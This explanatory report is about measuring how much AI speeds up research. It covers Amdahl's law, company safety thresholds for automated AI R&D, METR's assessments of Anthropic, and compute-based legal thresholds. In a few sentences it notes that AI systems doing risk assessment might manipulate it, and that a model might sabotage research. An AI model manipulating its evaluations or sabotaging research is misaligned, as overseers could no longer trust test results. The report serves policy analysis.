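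The age of these problems doesn't show how much time AI saved. AI took days to solve the 80-year-old Erdős conjecture, but few people were working on it at any one time, and nobody knows how long they would have taken to solve it without AI. Companies also announce their successes without necessarily listing the problems on which their models failed. Finished results are therefore weak evidence of how much AI speeds up mathematics, though they are strong evidence of what it can do. To estimate a rate, a regulator would need a list of problems fixed in advance, as in the physics test, with every attempt recorded.

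Counts of famous problems solved also don't measure practical importance. The matrix multiplication exponent describes how the number of steps grows for very large matrices and ignores constant factors, so a lower exponent may save no time at the sizes people use. A government that relied on such counts would learn that the models had become very capable, but not whether anyone could do something dangerous sooner.

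Software verification comes closer to a security measure. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases it had to repair bugs first. Such proofs used to take specialists years. Verifying the best-known example, the operating system core seL4, took 20 person-years.

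Claude did far less than 2,460 person-years of work (123 times 20), because many of the new proofs cover much narrower properties than the seL4 proof, which showed that the system's code does what its specification requires. One of the new proofs, for example, rules out memory errors in single-threaded test programs on inputs up to a set size. A fairer baseline is how long specialists with today's other tools would take to prove the same properties of the same libraries. The acceleration would probably still be large, because few organisations would have paid for 123 such projects before. It also benefits defenders, who can fix the bugs they find, although an attacker could use the same bugs against anyone who hasn't installed the fix.

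### Computer checks and laboratory experiments

Much of the difference between fields comes from how people check answers. A program can check a formal proof, so an agent can try an argument, see where it fails and try again many times without a person's help. Outsiders can also check the final result quickly. By 5 December, eleven days after OpenAI released the matrix proof, Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) had reported rebuilding the proof's Lean version and checking it with two separate programs.

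The user may not need to be an expert. Chandra and colleagues note that people with no formal mathematical training prompted some of the agents that solved open math problems. Without a reliable automatic check, these people would have had no good way to tell a correct proof from a plausible but wrong one.

A biologist who predicts what a protein does still has to make the protein and test it in a living system. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories can still run only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. The Pistoia Alliance, a life-sciences association, surveyed 300 industry leaders in spring 2026, R&D World reports. Of those leaders, 54% saw AI delivering value in regulatory submissions and reporting, and 1% saw it in the wet lab, where people handle chemicals and living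 material.

AI can still save a laboratory years if it suggests the right experiment early. Google DeepMind describes how José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, tested its Co-Scientist agent on a problem his team had spent most of a decade solving: how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. He described the problem to the agent before the team published its answer. Within two days, the agent returned five possible explanations, with the team's own hypothesis ranked first. Penadés would still have needed experiments to learn that only the first was correct. This is also a single success reported by the company that built the agent, and a regulator would want to know how often the agent's top suggestion is wrong.

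Without such tests, a long list of predictions can look like a huge acceleration. In 2023 DeepMind announced 2.2 million new crystal structures, which it called a tenfold expansion of the stable materials known to humanity. Understanding AI's *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype* reports that materials scientists who analysed the compounds judged them "mostly junk".

The division between mathematics and laboratory science isn't sharp. Stanford's AI institute, HAI (2026), finds that the clearest breakthroughs have come in fields with good existing data, including structural biology and materials science, where models can learn from many earlier experiments.

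### Why an average across science hides the security cases

Any average across science depends on which fields it includes and how it weights them. Medicine accounts for nearly 60% of the papers that Hao and colleagues studied, and they left out computer science and mathematics to separate the use of AI from its invention. That choice was reasonable for their purpose, but it makes the average less useful to a security regulator because it excludes the fields where AI has had its most dramatic results, including those most closely related to breaking into computers.

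As with national productivity, a small field can change enormously with little effect on the average. Suppose code-breaking made up one in every 1,000 research projects, and AI made it 20 times as fast and all other research 1.2 times as fast. Research would then be 1.22 times as fast on average, and surveys of scientists are not precise enough to distinguish that from 1.20.

The average can also overstate the risk. Most scientists' time savings come from reading, writing and data analysis, so the average could be high even if experiments take as long as before. A high average would therefore be a poor reason to restrict a model over biological risks, particularly as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial in a real laboratory, found that LLM assistance gave novices no significant benefit in completing a core set of tasks.

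A regulator that measures each kind of dangerous work separately should also record how people check whether a result works, because that affects how much warning defenders get. In software, an attacker can test an attack on a copy of the target and use it the same day, so defenders may get no warning. Someone still has to make and test a newly designed pathogen or toxin, which usually gives a government longer to respond.

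## When does time saved on tasks make a whole project faster?

Designing a toxin ten times as fast shortens only the design stage, so the whole project speeds up by less than ten times. The overall speedup depends on how much of the original time went into design.

The usual formula for this is Amdahl's law, which comes from computing. Amdahl (1967), then an engineer at IBM, argued against computers with many processors working side by side. About 40% of the instructions that computers executed were housekeeping, such as managing data, and these apparently had to run one after another. He thought engineers might halve that overhead but were very unlikely to cut it to a third of its size, so extra processors could make a computer at most five to seven times as fast. His paper contains no equation, but people now write his argument as one.

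Let p be the share of a project's original time that went into work AI can speed up, and let s be the acceleration of that work. The rest of the project, 1 − p, takes as long as before, while the accelerated part shrinks to p/s. The acceleration of the whole project is therefore

1/((1 − p) + p/s).

If a project has 20 weeks of desk work (reading, programming and calculation) followed by 30 weeks of laboratory experiments, the desk work's share of the total time, p, is 0.4. AI that makes the desk work ten times as fast cuts it to 2 weeks and the whole project from 50 weeks to 32, an acceleration of about 1.56. Even if the desk work took no time, the experiments would still take 30 weeks, so the acceleration cannot exceed 1.67. With the same AI, a project with 45 weeks of desk work and 5 of experiments (p = 0.9) would run about 5.3 times as fast.

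Testing a model on tasks can measure how much it speeds up desk work (s), but not the share of the project's original time that desk work took (p). If p is 0.4, raising s from 10 to 100 increases the project's acceleration only from 1.56 to 1.66. When a project is almost all desk work, though, a small error in p changes the acceleration a lot. At s = 100, the acceleration is about 9 if p is 0.9 and about 50 if p is 0.99.

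*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) applies similar arithmetic to a hypothetical three-year project. The project has 24 months of cognitive work, 9 months of laboratory work that AI and robots could speed up, and 3 months of waiting for biological processes such as cell growth. Doubling the speed of everything except the waiting cuts the project from 36 months to 19.5, making it about 1.8 times as fast. The paper also applies much larger factors, which studies had reported only for particular tasks: 100 for cognitive work and 25 for laboratory work. The project then takes 3.6 months, 83% of which is waiting. If only the cognitive work is sped up 100 times, the project still takes about a year.

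Eight senior biomedical researchers thought some of these factors were too high. All seven who gave a view on the factor for designing experiments said it was too high, and seven of the eight said the same of the factor for carrying them out. One pointed out that taking blood samples from 200 people takes a certain amount of time.

### What the formula leaves out

Amdahl's law applies most directly to steps that follow one another. If a team writes its analysis software during the ten weeks its cells take to grow, AI that finishes the software in one week instead of eight saves no calendar time. A regulator who added up the hours saved would overestimate how much sooner the project ends.

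Checking also reduces the gain. In the 50-week project, AI saves 18 weeks of desk work. If people need 5 extra weeks to check the AI's output, the acceleration falls from 1.56 to 1.35, and if they need 18 extra weeks, the project is no faster than it was without AI.

The slowest step can change too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that once AI was writing much more of the company's code, human review became a bottleneck. A value of p measured a year earlier, when writing the code took longer, would have been a poor guide to how much time further improvements in AI would save.

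Other omissions make the formula too pessimistic. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that people rarely keep a problem the same size when they get more computing power. His group at Sandia National Laboratories ran three physical simulations on 1,024 processors. Only 0.4–0.8% of the work had to happen in sequence, but that would have limited the speedup to about 110–200 times on a problem of fixed size. The group instead enlarged the problems, and the machine ran them more than 1,000 times as fast as a single processor would have.

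A laboratory can do the same when desk work takes less time. It could still spend 20 weeks on the project but screen 1,000 candidate compounds on a computer instead of 100, and it might end with a much better compound.

Or the laboratory could use AI to choose better experiments and run fewer of them. If the 30 weeks of experiments were three rounds of ten weeks, and better choices made one round sufficient, the project would take 12 weeks, an acceleration of 4.2. This exceeds the supposed maximum of 1.67, which holds only if the amount of laboratory work stays the same.

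People also shift their time towards tasks that AI has sped up. Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, considered a case in which researchers used to spend half their time coding. If they had kept code and other work in fixed proportions and AI had sped up only the coding, the amount of code could at most have doubled, because the other half of the work would have taken as long as before. An eightfold increase therefore means that they produced more code relative to other work.

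Kwa used standard economic models of how far one kind of work can replace another to estimate that coding agents had made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive. Some of his colleagues disagree. The estimate would be too high if AI code is much wordier than human code, or if people write a lot of code that is barely useful.

An organisation can also speed up a project by spending the money AI saves on the steps AI can't do. Jones (2025) models a laboratory that does this in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. In a simplified version, AI takes over nine-tenths of the tasks at almost no cost. The laboratory can then afford ten times as many people on each remaining task, so progress could be up to 100 times as fast, compared with ten times without the extra people. Jones's own example also makes the laboratory's existing machines infinitely productive, which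 raises the limit to 225 times. Having AI take over only a quarter of the human tasks lowers that limit to 4 times.

These are upper limits, and the assumption that more people make a task faster is often wrong. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) cites Brooks's law, the observation that adding people to a late project increases the time everyone spends communicating. Adding staff also won't make cells grow faster. Jones notes that a computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, but the understanding of economics has not advanced nearly as fast.

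Some work has no realistic baseline for measuring a speedup. In April 2026, Anthropic's model Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, but Anthropic presents this as work that wouldn't have happened without AI.

### Five measures of the same project

A rule could measure acceleration in at least five ways. Task time is how long a defined task takes. Output per person is the number of results divided by the working time people spend on them. Calendar time runs from the start of the project to a working result. The cost of a result includes wages, materials and computing. The skill needed is the least expertise people must have to reach the result. A tester can estimate it from how many members of a given group succeed.

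The 50-week project is an invented example that shows how much these can differ. Four people do the desk work, then two of them run the experiments. Each person costs $3,000 a week, and materials and equipment cost $200,000. AI costs $50,000 and reduces the desk work to 2 weeks. For the skill measure, ten recent graduates without specialist training attempt the same project.

| Measure | Without AI | With AI | Improvement |
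|---|---|---|---|
| Task time (desk work) | 20 weeks | 2 weeks | 10 times |
| Output per person | 1 result per 140 person-weeks | 1 result per 68 person-weeks | 2.06 times |
| Calendar time to a result | 50 weeks | 32 weeks | 1.56 times |
| Cost of a result | $620,000 | $454,000 | 1.37 times |
| Skill needed (graduates who succeed) | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | No finite factor |

A cut-off of 2 would cover this project if the rule used task time or output per person, though only narrowly for output per person. It would not cover the project if the rule used calendar time or cost. The change in skill can't be expressed as a factor, because the graduates went from being unable to get the result to being able to get it. A rule about skill would need a different kind of cut-off, such as the share of a specified group that succeeds.

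The measures also correspond to different dangers. Calendar time most directly affects lead time. Lower costs allow more groups to attempt a project, as do lower skill requirements, which open it to people with less expertise. Output per person matters most for a state laboratory with a fixed number of experts, because higher output could let it pursue several projects at once.

Task time is the easiest of the five to collect. METR (2026) used a language model to estimate how long the work in 5,305 records of coding sessions would have taken seven of its technical staff without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to 13. But the records cover only tasks for which people used the coding agent, so they can't be used to estimate p.

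Real projects rarely provide all five figures. Anthropic gave a group of AI agents an open safety problem, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible performance in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing and 800 hours of combined working time, roughly ten times the researchers' hours if they worked 40-hour weeks. Nobody knows how long the researchers would have needed to reach 97%, so we can't calculate how much faster the agents were at reaching it. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

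### How far organisations set the pace

Many slow steps consist of waiting for other people. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but argue that the pace of human and organisational change will limit how fast it transforms society. Even if AI finds new drugs much sooner, clinical trials will still take years because of regulation and safety risks. Consistent with this argument, scientists report a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, and software releases have risen much less than coding activity.

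They don't treat such delays as permanent. Once clinical trials are known to be the bottleneck, they want to know whether regulators could make trials faster, for instance by allowing more testing in computer simulations. In terms of Amdahl's law, such a reform speeds up part of the 1 − p that AI alone doesn't speed up.

Their argument concerns society as a whole and applies less well to a small group that wants one dangerous result. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite average waits of 50 to 138 days for ethics approval, and a study in which peer review took 17 weeks although each reviewer spent only about six hours per round. A group building a weapon would skip both. It would face other delays, such as the time needed to obtain materials without attracting attention, so a regulator can't simply reuse the value of p from a university laboratory.

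Purely computational research also has few of these delays, and *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of automated research, finds that AI systems perform best in this kind of work. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write that a company can use an improved model in its own AI research almost immediately, whereas it usually has to wait years for factories to produce better hardware.

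If AI did all of this research, p would be 1 and the limit in Amdahl's law would disappear. Progress would then depend on whether AI improved fast enough to make up for new ideas becoming harder to find. Chan and colleagues cite estimates from past AI research that suggest it would. If those estimates continued to hold and no other bottleneck emerged, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation.

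But there are other bottlenecks. Researchers need computing power for experiments, and a large training run can take three months or more. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it also takes a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm has improved a model. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that if a company's staff worked four times as fast but had no more computing power for experiments, its research would advance about 2.15 times as fast. AI progress overall, which also depends on larger training runs, would be about 1.75 times as fast. These figures rest on rough guesses about how much labour and computing each contribute. Other values that the author considers plausible would put the 2.15 anywhere from about 1.5 to 2.6.

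Kapoor and colleagues also take the automation of AI research seriously, but they see a growing gap between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. Computational research therefore seems to have few organisational delays but some human ones, mainly in choosing what to study and judging the results. Judging results is less of an obstacle for software attacks because they are easy to test.

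A speed-up can be more dangerous when slow organisations delay the defenders. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses, which spread by themselves, whereas people have to make vaccines and give them to each recipient. They think defenders have a better chance of keeping up in cybersecurity, where both sides can use AI. But Anthropic reports that after one of its models found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities, the bottleneck in cyber defence moved from finding flaws to patching them.

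Suppose attackers need 40 days to turn a newly published flaw into a working attack, and hospitals need 30 days to install the fix. The hospitals finish with 10 days to spare. If AI makes the attackers four times as fast and the hospitals still need 30 days, the attack is ready after 10 days and the hospitals are exposed for 20 days.

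## How do AI companies define and test for a speed-up of AI research?

AI companies have written more detailed acceleration thresholds for AI research than for any other field. These thresholds concern AI R&D automation, the use of AI to do the research and engineering that produce better AI. They appear in frontier safety frameworks, the published policies in which companies state which model capabilities trigger which safeguards.

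Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates from 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and OpenAI was still applying its two levels, High and Critical, in late summer 2026. Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The table compares these versions.

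| Threshold | Measured quantity | Cut-off | Baseline | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, pace | Rate of progress in overall AI capability | 2 times | Progress without significant help from AI | Stronger security, monitoring and reporting |
| Anthropic, substitution | Ability to replace research staff | All of them, at up to about 5 times the cost | Anthropic's own researchers and engineers | The same |
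| OpenAI, High | Help given to each researcher | Equal to a very good mid-career research engineer | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 | No release until safeguards are sufficient |
| OpenAI, Critical | Time needed for a new generation of models | One-fifth, for several months | Progress in 2024 | Safeguards during development too |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Rate of AI progress | "Substantially" faster | Historical rates | Tighter security for the model |
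| Google DeepMind, automation | Ability to do a research team's work | All of it, at similar cost | Any Google team improving AI | Still tighter security |

OpenAI sets its Critical level at a fivefold acceleration of AI research, while Anthropic sets its threshold at a twofold acceleration. A company could therefore pass Anthropic's threshold long before OpenAI's, although OpenAI also counts a model as Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist.

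Anthropic's pace threshold also requires that automating research plausibly account for much of the doubling, and that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The pace must be double both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

### What it means to double the pace

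Anthropic illustrates the doubling with effective compute, which combines the amount of computation used to train a model with the efficiency of the training methods. If a company uses three times as much computation as last year and its new methods are three times as efficient, its effective compute has grown ninefold. With last year's methods, it would have needed nine times last year's computation to train an equally good model.

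Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it grows 81-fold (9 × 9) in two years, so the threshold in this example is 81-fold growth in one year. A regulator who doubled the growth factor instead would set the threshold at 18-fold, which is far too low.

In this example, AI would have to make research on methods go three times as fast for overall progress to go twice as fast. If the company's computation still only triples each year, its methods must become 27 times as efficient in a year to reach 81, an improvement that would take three years at the old pace.

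Doubling researchers' productivity would probably not be enough, as Anthropic's policy acknowledges, since progress also depends on computing power.

### Why the definitions keep changing

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024. It feared that AI might progress faster than it could evaluate the risks, and thought that automated AI research might give early warning of automation in other fields. In March 2025 it split the threshold into two levels. A model reached the lower level if it could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher level if it could dramatically accelerate the growth of effective compute. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. Doubling that pace would fit two years of growth into one, an increase of roughly 1,000-fold.

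In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, it replaced both levels in version 3.0 of the policy. The new threshold referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, but Anthropic clarified in version 3.1, in April, that it meant the pace of progress itself.

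In its July revision, Anthropic decided that AI would not meet the threshold by merely offsetting a slowdown. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress, but AI kept it at the old pace. The pace is then double what it would have been without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic excluded this case because the other factors might go on cancelling out AI's contribution. It wants the threshold to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, which it concedes "has proven difficult to operationalize".

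That exclusion makes some sense for a government concerned with lead time, since dangerous capabilities would arrive no sooner than the old trend suggested. But the company in this example would depend on AI for half its progress, and a model that sabotaged its research could do a lot of damage. Anthropic has a separate threshold for that danger, based on how much it relies on AI systems and what those systems can access.

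Google DeepMind, by contrast, made its definition less precise. The February 2025 version of its framework gave a doubling as an example of substantial acceleration and named 2020–2024 as the baseline. The September version dropped both, which leaves Google more room to decide whether a given speed-up counts.

### Tests on research tasks

Companies can see the pace of progress only after better models exist, so they and outside evaluators also test whether current models can do research. A widely used measure is METR's time horizon. Testers record how long skilled people take on a set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a task that takes people two hours in only ten minutes, or may fail at it.

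In March 2025 METR found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown 3.3-fold a year. If the pace doubled, the horizon would double every three and a half months, or grow nearly 11-fold a year. This measure has the advantage that its unit, hours of human work, is meaningful outside AI. But evaluators have to build and time longer tasks as models improve, and METR reports that research-related capabilities are getting harder to measure.

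A time horizon is also weak evidence of whether a model chooses worthwhile experiments, a skill that matters most when computing power is scarce. A model could complete long programming tasks and still waste computing power on experiments from which researchers learn little.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers models from February to July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that the company's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning models scored too high for the tests to distinguish a strong researcher from a stronger one. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence.

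Companies can survey their staff when tests saturate, but surveys have problems too. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR criticised the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, much of the other evidence, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration, was not public.

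Anthropic's policy warns that AI systems that come to do much of the research might also do much of the risk assessment, and might be capable of manipulating it. Evaluators could then trust a test score only as much as they trusted the model that helped produce it.

### The dispute over whether progress has sped up

In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was accelerating its research "by less than a factor of 2" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it also thought the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that the private figures implied an acceleration of 1.97.

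In the ninefold example, an acceleration of 1.97 means that effective compute grows 76-fold in a year, compared with 81-fold at the cut-off. No available measurement is precise enough to distinguish the two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considered it plausible that the company had already crossed its own threshold.

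METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) went further than any earlier outside study of a company's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks. They held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test results, training computation, staff numbers and AI use.

The main measure in METR's estimate was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many tests on a single scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified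 tasks had roughly doubled in pace, though it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

Treating the index as a measure of Anthropic's threshold also assumes that each ninefold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points to the score. Otherwise, a doubling of the score's yearly rise would not correspond to effective compute growing 81-fold a year instead of ninefold. If points get easier to earn higher up the scale, the score's rise will speed up even if growth in effective compute does not.

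METR also had to estimate how much of the speed-up AI had caused. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the speed-up, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. For an acceleration of 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier rate. An overall pace of 2 could still meet Anthropic's threshold, because the policy requires only that AI account for a substantial part of the doubling.

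The evidence for AI development as a whole is weaker. As of August 2026, Epoch AI had found no visible speed-up in general capability. METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR suggests that the gap may arise because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to such tests less than other companies do. A real speed-up at one company could also take time to show up in a measure of the whole field.

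The combined revenue of several companies can accelerate even if each company grows at a constant rate. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, had grown 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing 3–4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold. If the larger of two companies starts with nine times the revenue of the smaller and grows 3.5-fold a year while the smaller grows 10-fold, their total grows about 4.2-fold in the first year and 5.1-fold in the second. A measure of the best available model could accelerate in the same way when a company that improves faster takes the lead.

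The choice of baseline matters just as much. Suppose a company's models improved by 10 points a year up to 2024, by 14 in 2025 because of better hardware, and by 20 in 2026 with help from AI. Progress in 2026 is twice as fast as it was up to 2024, but only 1.43 times as fast as in 2025. Under Anthropic's policy, the baseline would be the 2025 rate if that rate had lasted for at least three generations of models and AI had not already contributed significantly to it. Anthropic was fairly confident in August that factors other than AI had caused the actual speed-up in 2025, and METR also thinks such factors probably contributed to the faster progress late that year.

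Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's October assessment as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed it by 15 July, but this doesn't contradict Cotra, who was writing in November with more recent data.

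Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over that period. But a year of faster progress on tasks with clear answers is weak evidence for a prediction about research in general.

### Anthropic decides that it has met the threshold

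Anthropic took the unusual step of announcing its decision in the draft prospectus for its public share offering. Zinner compared three versions. In the first, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might recognise a significant acceleration only after the fact. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

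A day earlier, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the document describing the model's tests and risks) had said that Anthropic did not think the model had met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other a trend. The policy allows Anthropic to act on a doubling it expects as well as one it observes, which is useful because test results lag behind the research that produced them. But the filing does not name the future models or say how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when, so outsiders can't check the forecast.

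The threshold does not trigger an automatic pause. Anthropic plans ambitious security projects, detailed logs of all critical AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and better internal testing for ways around its safeguards. It also plans to report on these measures and have an outside expert review the reports. Some of this work began before the November decision. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says the company met its goal for internal safeguard testing on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the outside testers it pays to find weaknesses.

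The policy separately recommends much stricter measures for the whole industry, such as security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing a model. Anthropic says it cannot commit to these measures unless others do too, because less careful competitors might overtake a company that held back. It promises to delay development as needed if it has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The policy defines a "highly capable" model as one that crosses the automated research threshold. It is unclear how that definition applies when Anthropic has met the threshold because of a trend but says its newest released model has not met it.

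On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay on pacing AI development. Anthropic can still use new models in its own research during such a pause, and that research is the activity the threshold concerns.

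### A precise definition without a fixed test

A company can define a threshold precisely without saying how to measure it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. The scores depend partly on the researchers' judgement and are based on what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do.

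Anthropic's current policy answers part of this criticism. It gives a number for the doubling, an example and a rule for choosing the baseline. But Anthropic says it cannot provide "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will decide whether a threshold has been passed. The policy also doesn't require any particular index, margin of error or method for working out AI's share of the speed-up, so two analysts could follow the definition exactly and reach estimates as different as 1.4 and 1.9.

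Anthropic has defended this flexibility since 2024, when it stopped using tests specified in advance. It argued that such tests might miss new risks or turn out to be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. Its research tests saturated in 2026, which supports that argument. But a company that chooses its test after seeing the results can choose one that favors it. It could keep some flexibility by publishing the test and margin of error for each reporting period before it begins.

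OpenAI's threshold has attracted similar criticism. The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that the system card for GPT-5.5 listed outside evaluators for biology and cybersecurity but none for self-improvement. It also objects that OpenAI never defines which safeguards would be good enough at the Critical level. OpenAI's framework provides for advice from outside experts, but an internal group of company leaders recommends which safeguards are required.

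Outside review helps only to the extent that reviewers are allowed to report what they find. Anthropic gave METR extensive access but redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic explained that the information "could accelerate other AI developers", which is a reasonable concern if the threshold exists because faster AI research is dangerous. The redactions also mean that the public has to trust METR's summary. GovAI, an AI governance research group, wrote in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the new reports under the February rewrite make Anthropic more transparent but still rely largely on self-reporting. GovAI nevertheless thought it better for a company to be honest about its limits than to retain promises it would not follow in practice.

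### What other fields could borrow

Anthropic's policy names energy, robotics and weapons development as other fields where automated research could threaten international security. For now the company tests only AI research, partly because that is easier to assess. For other fields, a regulator could still reuse several parts of the definition, including the comparison with a past pace of progress, the requirement that AI plausibly caused much of the change, and the option to act on a forecast.

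The measurement would be much harder to reuse. Researchers can run a new AI model on hundreds of standard tests within days and put the results on the same scale as those of its predecessors. Progress in designing toxins has no comparable tests or scale, and no obvious equivalent of effective compute. Anthropic can also see its own staff, spending and failed experiments, whereas a regulator would know too little about a foreign weapons laboratory's usual pace to tell when it had doubled.

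For weapons, the substitution approach looks more promising. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons is whether a well-resourced team could use a model to do what would otherwise require recruiting a world-leading specialist. The policy illustrates this with a team that has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, specialists who number only in the hundreds, and a baseline world with only the best AI models of 2023. The fixed date prevents the baseline from rising as better models come out. A regulator could test parts of this threshold by comparing teams that have the model with teams that do not, without knowing how fast any weapons programme was moving before.

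## What do existing laws and bills use as thresholds?

Most laws and bills on advanced AI use proxy thresholds, based on the computation used to train a model or the money its developer earns and spends. Two bills from June 2026 name accelerated or automated research, but neither gives a number for how much acceleration is too much.

### Computation as a stand-in for danger

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set its main threshold at 10²⁶ operations used to train a model. An operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would take about 29 days to reach that total. A company training a model above the threshold had to tell the government about the training, the results of its safety tests and how it protected the model from theft.

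The order defined dangerous models by the uplift they could provide, including models that could help non-experts make weapons by "substantially lowering the barrier of entry". But it left the Commerce Department to work out which models companies had to report, and applied the computation threshold in the meantime, presumably because there was no agreed test for "substantially". The threshold was still in place when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, set up a voluntary framework instead.

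Order 14110 also set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. This was a thousand times lower than the order's general threshold, so it covered specialised models too small to reach the general one. Few other legal thresholds for AI vary by field, although the dangers clearly differ between fields.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold, but may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as test results and number of business users. Developers of models classified as posing systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect the models and report serious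 incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025.

The EU AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, and it leaves national security to the member states. A general-purpose model sold to the public remains covered even if an army also buys it. A system that a defence ministry uses only for its own weapons research is exempt, however much it speeds up that research. The act can therefore address a public model that might help a terrorist, but it has no threshold for when a government's own accelerated research becomes a security problem.

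### Tests of size and spending

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in the revoked order. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year have heavier duties. They must publish a safety framework and summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, which could include use in AI research.

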